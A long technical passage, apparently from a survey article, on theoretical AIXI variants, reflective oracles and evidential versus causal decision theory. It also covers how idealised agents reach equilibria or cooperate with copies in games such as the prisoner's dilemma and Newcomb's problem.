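Each stage has finitely many possible tables, so the program eventually stops revising its choice at any given stage. The answers converge to those of a reflective oracle. Reflective oracles in general therefore can't be used to determine which programs will halt, because their random answers provide too little information.

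Wyeth and Hutter think this makes reflective AIXI easier to approximate than ordinary AIXI. One can stop the calculation at any time and get a provisional action, and with enough time the action probabilities approach the correct ones. Leike and Hutter had shown that ordinary AIXI with an infinite future can be approximated this way only if the agent settles for nearly optimal actions.

### What the agents learn to play

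Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents play a Nash equilibrium if they know the game and choose with a reflective oracle. In matching pennies, each chooses heads half the time. The randomness comes from the oracle, so the agents don't need a special rule for mixing their choices.

Showing that agents can learn an equilibrium is harder when they don't know each other's strategies. Leike and colleagues claimed in 2016 that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied immediately, as long as the players knew the game and knew that the others were Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, concede that it didn't fully formulate or prove this claim. They prove it for known repeated games and show that the players needn't know that the others are Bayesian.

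The class of strategies computable with a reflective oracle avoids Nachbar's results because it lacks purity. One strategy in the class uses a numbered list of all machines. At step t, it asks the oracle what machine t would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, and the one at number 50, for example, is certain to differ from this strategy at step 50. No deterministic strategy in the class can therefore keep to the actions that this strategy might take, as purity would require.

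Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different difficulty in 2001. They added a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each payoff in matching pennies. Heads and tails are then almost never worth exactly the same to a player, so rational players won't randomise. They must therefore either fail to predict each other or pass up easy wins. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their framework doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. The oracle also determines how to complete the probabilities of machines that never halt, which gives it enough influence over the players' beliefs to make ties exact. This answers the mathematical objection, but it makes the equilibrium depend on a very precise adjustment that real players have no obvious way to make.

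Bayesian agents that don't know the game they are playing may never reach an equilibrium. In an example from Leike and colleagues, player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, while player 2 always chooses heads. Player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds, though either player could win every round by exploiting the other's pattern. Dogmatic priors can stop both from trying, because they make each player expect to lose all future reward if it departs from its routine.

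Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling. The agent picks one environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. This makes it explore enough to learn. In any computable game, if all the players do this, the probability that a given player's policy is within ε of a best response approaches 1 for every positive ε. Wyeth and colleagues' proof requires prior weights that sum to 1 and that a program can calculate to any chosen accuracy. AIXI's usual weights don't meet this requirement.

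*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) warns that convergence to an equilibrium doesn't imply cooperation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it is also an equilibrium for both players to always defect, and which equilibrium the players reach depends on their priors and on chance.

### Dependence on the oracle

If a game has several equilibria, different reflective oracles can lead the same agents to different ones. An example is a game in which two drivers approach each other and each gets a reward of 1 if they choose the same side of the road and 0 otherwise.

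| Equilibrium | Probability that each driver chooses left | Expected reward for each |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose left | 1 | 1 |
| Both choose right | 0 | 1 |
| Each tosses a fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle produces each equilibrium of such a game. The drivers' programs and payoffs therefore don't determine which side they choose, or even whether they avoid a crash.

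The players also need to share an oracle. If one driver's oracle selects left and the other's selects right, they will crash even though each has chosen well according to its own oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people, but speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to accept for an agent that uses one oracle to model both itself and its environment. The choice of oracle also affects whether the agent can be approximated, because some reflective oracles are not limit computable.

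Even with a suitable oracle, reflective AIXI has unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter consider its main limitation. They say it is unclear how such a model would treat an agent that improves itself.

Reflective oracles don't make copies cooperate. Two identical agents in a single prisoner's dilemma can use the oracle to predict each other correctly, but the game's only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. Each agent compares its options by varying its own action while holding the other's behaviour fixed. *Self-reflective AIXI* and the agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* use the same kind of oracle but also predict their own actions, so they can treat their own choice as evidence about what a copy will do.

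## Agents that predict their own actions

An agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what a copy will do only if it assigns probabilities to its own actions. AIXI does not do this, but several of its variants do. In some of these, what the agent learns about its own policy can change its beliefs about its environment.

### Evidence from one action or from a whole plan

The causal and evidential formulas given earlier cover a single choice. Everitt and colleagues extended them to an agent that acts many times. In their model, a hidden state influences both what the agent does and what it perceives. In the parasite example, the hidden state is whether the agent is infected, and the model includes the probability that an infected agent pets a kitten. Past actions are evidence about the hidden state whichever theory the agent follows, but the theories differ on how to treat actions it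 hasn't taken yet.

| Theory | What the agent conditions on when it estimates the hidden state |
|---|---|
| Causal | The history |
| Action-evidential | The history and the next action |
| Policy-evidential | The history, the next action and all later planned actions |

There is only one causal theory because intervening on an action gives no evidence about the hidden state. Adding interventions on later actions therefore doesn't change the prediction of the next percept.

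The two evidential theories differ in a longer version of the parasite problem, in which the agent can pay a doctor to remove any parasite before it knows whether it will meet a kitten. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all agents are infected, that a kitten turns up half the time, and that infected agents pet it 80% of the time and healthy ones 20%. An action-evidential agent is 50% sure that it is infected when it decides whether to pay. A policy-evidential agent also treats its plan never to pet a kitten as evidence, even though it may not meet one. An infected agent's behaviour fits that plan with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and a healthy agent's with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. The policy-evidential agent is therefore 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 40% sure that it is infected, so it has less reason to pay the doctor.

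Everitt and colleagues also give two longer versions of Newcomb's problem. In one, the agent can first pay $300,000 for a contract that will fine it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. In the other, it can look into the opaque box before choosing.

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb with a contract | Doesn't sign, takes one box | Doesn't sign, takes one box | Signs, takes one box |
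| Newcomb with a look | Doesn't look, takes one box | Doesn't look, takes one box | Indifferent to looking, takes both |
| Parasite with a doctor | Sees the doctor, wouldn't pet | Skips the doctor, wouldn't pet | Sees the doctor, would pet |

The causal agent signs only if the predictor hasn't yet made its forecast. With a perfect predictor it ends up with $700,000, compared with $1,000 if it doesn't sign and $1,000,000 for the evidential agents. The evidential agents refuse a free look inside the box because, once they knew what was in it, their choice would no longer be evidence about its contents and they would take both boxes.

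Another difficulty with causal agents is that their behaviour depends on how the model is written. The hidden state can be replaced with randomness in the percepts without changing the probability of any history. The evidential agents then behave as before, but the causal agent behaves like the action-evidential one. Everitt and colleagues say that how to divide uncertainty between the hidden state and the percepts in general is an open question.

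### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that knows a lot about itself can reason its way to a bad choice. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent knows its own program, which searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one where x is larger than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

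The statement S, "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0", may make this unsafe, even though it looks safe.

1. If the agent found a proof of S, it would take the five.
2. It would then get $5, so the first half of S would be true.
3. It would not take the ten. In ordinary logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the second half of S would be true as well.
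4. The agent can follow these steps, so it can prove that S is true if S is provable.
5. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself.

Given enough time, the agent therefore finds a proof of S and takes the five.

Credences can produce the same result without any proofs. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that it will take the five and get $5, and gives the other 0.1% of its credence to a world in which it takes the ten and the bill is fake. Its expected reward is $5 given that it takes the five and $0 given that it takes the ten, so it takes the five, as it expected to, and never finds out that the ten was real.

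This agent gives both actions a positive credence, as Hoang requires, and its choice is counterfactually optimal. It can also be confident that it will choose well by its own credences, so it avoids the conclusion of Theorem 1, but it still loses $5.

### Self-AIXI and prior independence

AIXI plans its later actions by exhaustive search. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), define an agent called Self-AIXI, which predicts its later actions instead. It has a mixture ξ over environments, like AIXI, and a second mixture ζ over policies, which it uses to predict itself. At each step it takes the action with the highest value of

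Q(h, a)

which is the total reward it expects if it takes action a after history h and then behaves as ζ predicts.

At first, ζ may predict that the agent will act poorly. The agent still picks the best present action it can, given that prediction. As these actions accumulate in its history, ζ learns to predict more like them. The predicted future improves, and the agent can then choose better in the present. Game-playing programs such as MuZero similarly use a network trained to predict the moves that a search would select. In the experiments of Catt and colleagues, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

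They also prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's under two assumptions. One is that the class of policies contains Self-AIXI itself. The other, which they call "sensible off-policy", limits how much the agent's shortfall can grow if it departs from its policy. The shortfall is the gap between the best possible value and the value of the agent's policy. The expected shortfall after the worst action the agent could take next must be less than 1/γ times the expected shortfall after the action it does take, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the limit is about 1.11 times.

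Wyeth objects that the paper gives no example of a class that contains the agent, though reflective oracles can supply one. He also thinks the limit on unusual actions essentially assumes the conclusion. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the limit holds except in exotic cases.

Self-AIXI's beliefs about itself and the world are not coupled. Its prior weight for a policy π together with an environment ν is

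w(π, ν) = w(π) × w(ν)

Under prior independence, percepts change only the weights Self-AIXI gives to environments, and its own actions change only the weights it gives to policies. So if it finds out that it tends to cooperate, it learns nothing from this about whether another agent will.

Prior independence can hold where reward independence fails, as in Hoang's game. Emma is certain of Omega's rule and would remain certain whatever she learned about Dan's program, but the reward for a box depends on her credence that Dan will take it. The reverse happens in the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Reward independence holds because an agent that cooperates gets the reward for mutual cooperation however likely it thought it was to cooperate. But if the agent learned its own policy, it would also learn the copy's, so the two policies aren't independent under a prior that takes the copying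 into account.

### Joint AIXI and actions as evidence

Wyeth and Hutter study Joint AIXI, a more direct way to put AIXI inside its world. It uses a single universal distribution for the entire sequence of actions and percepts, so each hypothesis must predict both, whereas AIXI's environments predict only the percepts.

Actions then become evidence about the world. Suppose an agent has two equally likely hypotheses. According to hypothesis A, it takes action L with probability 0.8, and L pays 1. According to hypothesis B, it takes L with probability 0.2, and L pays 0. If it takes L, the probability of A rises to

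0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

so L has an expected reward of 0.8. An agent that ignored the evidence from its own action would expect only 0.5. If another action paid 0.6 for certain, the two agents would choose differently. In the earlier calculation that added self-predictions to AIXI, the credence in the action cancelled because it was the same for every environment. Here it doesn't cancel, because each hypothesis gives the action a different probability.

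Whether L is a good choice depends on why the agent's habits are correlated with rewards. If someone trained the agent to like actions that bring high rewards, its inclination towards L is useful evidence that L is such an action. If the correlation is like the one between the parasite and petting kittens, choosing L is evidence of a high reward but does not cause it.

Like AIXI, Joint AIXI plans all its later actions, but at each point in the plan it conditions only on the actions taken by then. It therefore follows action-evidential decision theory.

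Joint AIXI uses one distribution to predict both its actions and its percepts, and this distribution can fail to learn a rule that AIXI's mixture learns. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment whose percept repeats the agent's last action, 0 for 0 and 1 for 1. AIXI's mixture includes this environment with some fixed weight, so it learns the rule whatever the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's distribution gives to the correct percepts, taken together, falls to zero. Their proof adapts a 2011 result by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane on predicting selected bits of a sequence.

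No program can generate such a sequence of actions, so every hypothesis that predicts the whole history eventually gets some actions wrong. Hypotheses therefore gain or lose weight according to how well they predict the actions, even if they predict percepts poorly.

Like AIXI's environments, the distribution may assign some probability to the world ending. Dividing the other probabilities by their total makes them sum to one. For example, if the correct percept has probability 0.60 and the wrong one 0.01, the corrected figures are about 0.98 and 0.02. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with this correction the agent's predictions become accurate in every deterministic environment, even if an adversary selects the actions. Therefore, in the copying environment, the uncorrected distribution never comes to assign more probability to the wrong percept than to the right one. It does, however, keep assigning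 too much probability to the world ending.

They don't know whether the correction also works in environments that involve chance, but they think it's unlikely to. They let an adversary pick the actions, so they also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful sequences itself.

Wyeth and Hutter also mention a mixture that avoids the problem. It turns each joint hypothesis into an environment before averaging, then updates the weights using only the percepts. Some of its hypotheses can still link actions to percepts as an evidential reasoner would, but an action no longer counts as evidence for or against a hypothesis. This mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture gives it, so it learns whatever AIXI's mixture can learn.

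### Self-reflective AIXI

Joint AIXI is too complex to be one of its own hypotheses, so it is not guaranteed to learn to predict itself. In July 2025, Wyeth described self-reflective AIXI, which also uses a single mixture over actions and percepts but includes every machine with access to a reflective oracle. The agent is such a machine, so its mixture contains a true hypothesis about itself (a "grain of truth"), and its predictions of its own behaviour become accurate.

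Self-reflective AIXI plans only one step ahead. It rates each action by the total reward it expects afterwards, using the mixture to predict its own later actions. A robot running self-reflective AIXI could therefore learn that it misbehaves in irradiated rooms and stay out of them, which a robot running AIXI would not do.

The agent can also do worse because it doubts its own later actions. In Wyeth's "sink or swim" example, an agent that is an excellent swimmer would like to move to another island, but after jumping into the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island 1 and drowning 0. If the agent is only 40% sure that it would swim after jumping, jumping is worth 0.4, so it stays and never discovers that it would have swum. AIXI would jump, because it assumes that it will take the best action at every later step. An agent can't both make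 this assumption and allow for actions that it doesn't control, unless it can tell which actions it controls.

Wyeth tried to prove that a small amount of self-distrust does little harm. His theorem concerns a deterministic environment and an agent that gives a weight of at least 1 − δ to the hypothesis "this is the true environment, and I follow my actual policy". It was meant to show that the agent's policy is nearly optimal if δ is small enough. He has since marked the theorem as broken. One step of the proof assumes that the agent doesn't undervalue actions it wouldn't take, which is false in general. He suggests that a special kind of oracle might allow a repair but doesn't think the theorem is true as stated.

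The islands example shows how this can fail. Suppose the agent gives 99% of its weight to the true environment together with its actual policy, which is to stay, and 1% to a world in which it jumps and drowns. Jumping has probability zero under the first hypothesis, so when the agent conditions on jumping, only the second remains and it expects to drown. It therefore stays, as the first hypothesis predicted, and gets 0.5 instead of 1. The result is the same if the 99% is raised to 99.9999%. This is the five-and-ten problem, and it occurs even though the agent is almost completely right about itself.

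Wyeth discusses what might happen if self-reflective AIXI read its own source code and became nearly certain of what it would choose. It would never divide by zero, because its mixture gives every finite history a positive probability. How it would behave as the probabilities it gives some actions approach zero is an open problem.

Wyeth also finds that prior independence matters less once both mixtures can use a reflective oracle. Self-AIXI's combined distribution and self-reflective AIXI's joint distribution then each give every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it. An agent that starts with separate beliefs about its actions and its world can approximately learn that they are linked, and an agent that starts with coupled beliefs can learn that they aren't. But the fixed fraction can make a large difference before the agents have learned from enough experience,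 and neither agent learns much about actions it never takes.

### Universes and functional similarity

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025), by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google and elsewhere, studies how agents with coupled beliefs behave when they interact. Its embedded Bayesian agents have beliefs about universes. A universe is a rule that gives the probability of every action and percept in a history, so it describes both the agent and its surroundings. At each step, the agent updates the weights it gives to universes twice, once after its own action and once after the percept. It chooses actions by the action-evidential rule. The paper adopts this rule partly because it makes new kinds of cooperation possible, and partly because present AI models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow causal interventions.

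The agent must give every action a positive probability after every history. This condition, called a grain of uncertainty in the paper, serves the same purpose as Hoang's Definition 2. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to satisfy the condition.

If every universe is deterministic, taking an action rules out all the universes in which the agent does something else. The agent therefore chooses as if its action decided which universe it lives in, and it picks the action for which the remaining universes are most rewarding.

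The paper measures how far a prior links a policy π to an environment ν by

S = log [w(π, ν) / (w(π) × w(ν))]

and calls this the degree of functional similarity. It is zero for every pair if the prior is independent. Suppose two players each either cooperate or defect, both policies are equally likely, and the agent is 20% sure that the other player is a copy. The probability that both cooperate is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.3. With independent beliefs it would be 0.25, so S is log₂(0.3 / 0.25), or about 0.26 bits. For a universe in which the players differ, S is about −0.32 bits.

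These figures also affect how fast the agent can learn. By a standard theorem, the agent's total prediction error in a universe is at most the negative logarithm of that universe's prior weight. In this example, coupling lowers the limit by 0.26 bits in universes where the players are alike and raises it by 0.32 bits in universes where they differ. However, these limits may be loose, and the paper notes that some strongly coupled priors make exactly the same predictions as independent ones.

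A fully planning agent with an independent prior behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent that treats itself as separate from its environment. The paper argues that the prior shouldn't be independent. Agents may resemble each other because they share genes or a base model, or because they have found the same solution to a problem. Also, a program for a universe with two identical agents needs to describe the agent only once, so a prior that favours short programs gives such a universe extra weight. The paper proves that a Solomonoff prior over universes always links the agent's policy to its environment.

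### Cooperation between copies

In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Two embedded Bayesian agents play repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. They are identical, but neither knows this. Each starts with some credence that the other is a copy of itself, and assumes that otherwise the other's policy is drawn independently from the same prior.

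The following figures are invented. Each agent is initially 10% sure that the other is a copy, and in each of the first few rounds, half of the policies that have defected so far would cooperate next.

| Round | Credence that the other is a copy | Expected reward, cooperate | Expected reward, defect | Both play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.90 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.18 | 1.18 | 1.82 | Defect |
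| 3 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 1.69 | Defect |
| 4 | 0.47 | 1.47 | 1.53 | Defect |
| 5 | 0.64 | 1.64 | 1.36 | Cooperate |

Each round of matching moves is evidence that the players are copies, because one policy that keeps defecting would then explain both records, while two separate policies would have to match by chance. Once an agent is more than 50% sure that the other is a copy, cooperating has the higher expected reward, and the two then cooperate forever. If the other player were an unrelated agent that always defects, the first attempt to cooperate would earn 0 and prove that they weren't copies, so the agent would make this mistake only once.

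Whether they ever reach this point depends on the prior. Let m be the prior weight of the policies that would defect forever against a defector, and let α be the initial credence in a copy. The agents come to cooperate only if

α > m / (1 + m)

With α = 0.1, m must be below 1/9. Otherwise matching defections never become strong enough evidence, and both agents defect forever.

The paper calls an outcome a subjective embedded equilibrium if each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs give the right probabilities for the histories that actually occur. Agents with a grain of truth approach such an equilibrium in repeated games when they can see each other's moves and know their own payoffs. If their beliefs about themselves are independent of their beliefs about others, they approach an ordinary Nash equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, both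 agents defect in that equilibrium.

Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium even in one round. Suppose each agent assigns probability 1 − ε to both cooperating and ε to both defecting, and let ε shrink towards zero. Each agent expects a reward of 2 given that it cooperates, but only 1 given that it defects, since it then expects the other to defect too. Both therefore cooperate, and neither sees anything that contradicts its beliefs.

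But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, for agents who each expect the other to defect whatever they do. In both cases the agents predict the outcome correctly. They differ only in what they believe would follow from the action they don't take, which they never observe.

The paper therefore also defines an embedded equilibrium, in which all agents share a distribution over possible universes. This distribution determines what an agent should infer when it considers an action to which its policy gives probability zero. It might reflect genetic kinship, or a designer's decision to make an agent play against itself. The right distribution is clear for exact copies, but the modeller has to choose one for agents that are only partly alike, and whether cooperation is rational depends on that choice.

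### Whether Hoang's problem returns

All these agents have credences that a predictor could use. The question is whether any environment among their hypotheses can access those credences and base rewards on them.

| Agent | Prior beliefs about self and world | Later actions | Whether its hypotheses can include a reader of its credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-AIXI | Independent | Predicted | Depends on the chosen classes |
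| Joint AIXI | Coupled | Planned | Only one that uses estimates |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Coupled | Predicted | Yes, through the oracle |
| Embedded Bayesian agents | Coupled, unless the prior is independent | Planned or partly predicted | Yes, in the universal version |

No program can calculate joint AIXI's credences exactly, so Hoang's Omega isn't among joint AIXI's hypotheses. The universal version of the embedded Bayesian agent can use reflective oracles or a new device, the reflective universal inductor, which is a predictor that the programs in its own class can consult. The paper proves that such a predictor exists.

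Suppose a self-reflective agent repeatedly plays the two-box game in which Omega uses the oracle to put the reward in the box that the agent is less likely to take, a case none of these papers discusses. Everything in the game is a machine in the agent's class, so the agent must learn to predict its own actions. If its credence that it will take box 1 is 0.4, the reward is in box 1. If the agent has worked out the rule, it is then certain to take box 1, so its forecast was wrong by 0.6. Such errors can't continue if the agent's self-predictions become accurate.

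The agent's credence could reach exactly 1/2, where the oracle may answer at random and both boxes look equally good. Otherwise, the agent falls into a predictable routine in which it always opens an empty box and wrongly believes that the other box would be no better. In both cases it can expect to choose well by its own credences, so Hoang's problem doesn't return in its original form.

This lowers the agent's reward. In the earlier repeated game, Dan won every round because Emma never learned to predict him. The self-reflective agent predicts itself and wins about half the rounds in the first outcome and none in the second.

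This escape relies on the oracle's random answers. It isn't available to an agent on an ordinary computer, because Omega can run a copy of the agent and apply Hoang's fixed rule. If the agent knows this, Theorem 1 applies to it as it does to Emma. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* presents its agents as an idealised model of AI systems built on foundation models, which also predict a mixed stream of actions and observations. Anyone with a copy of such a system could read the probabilities it gives to its next action.
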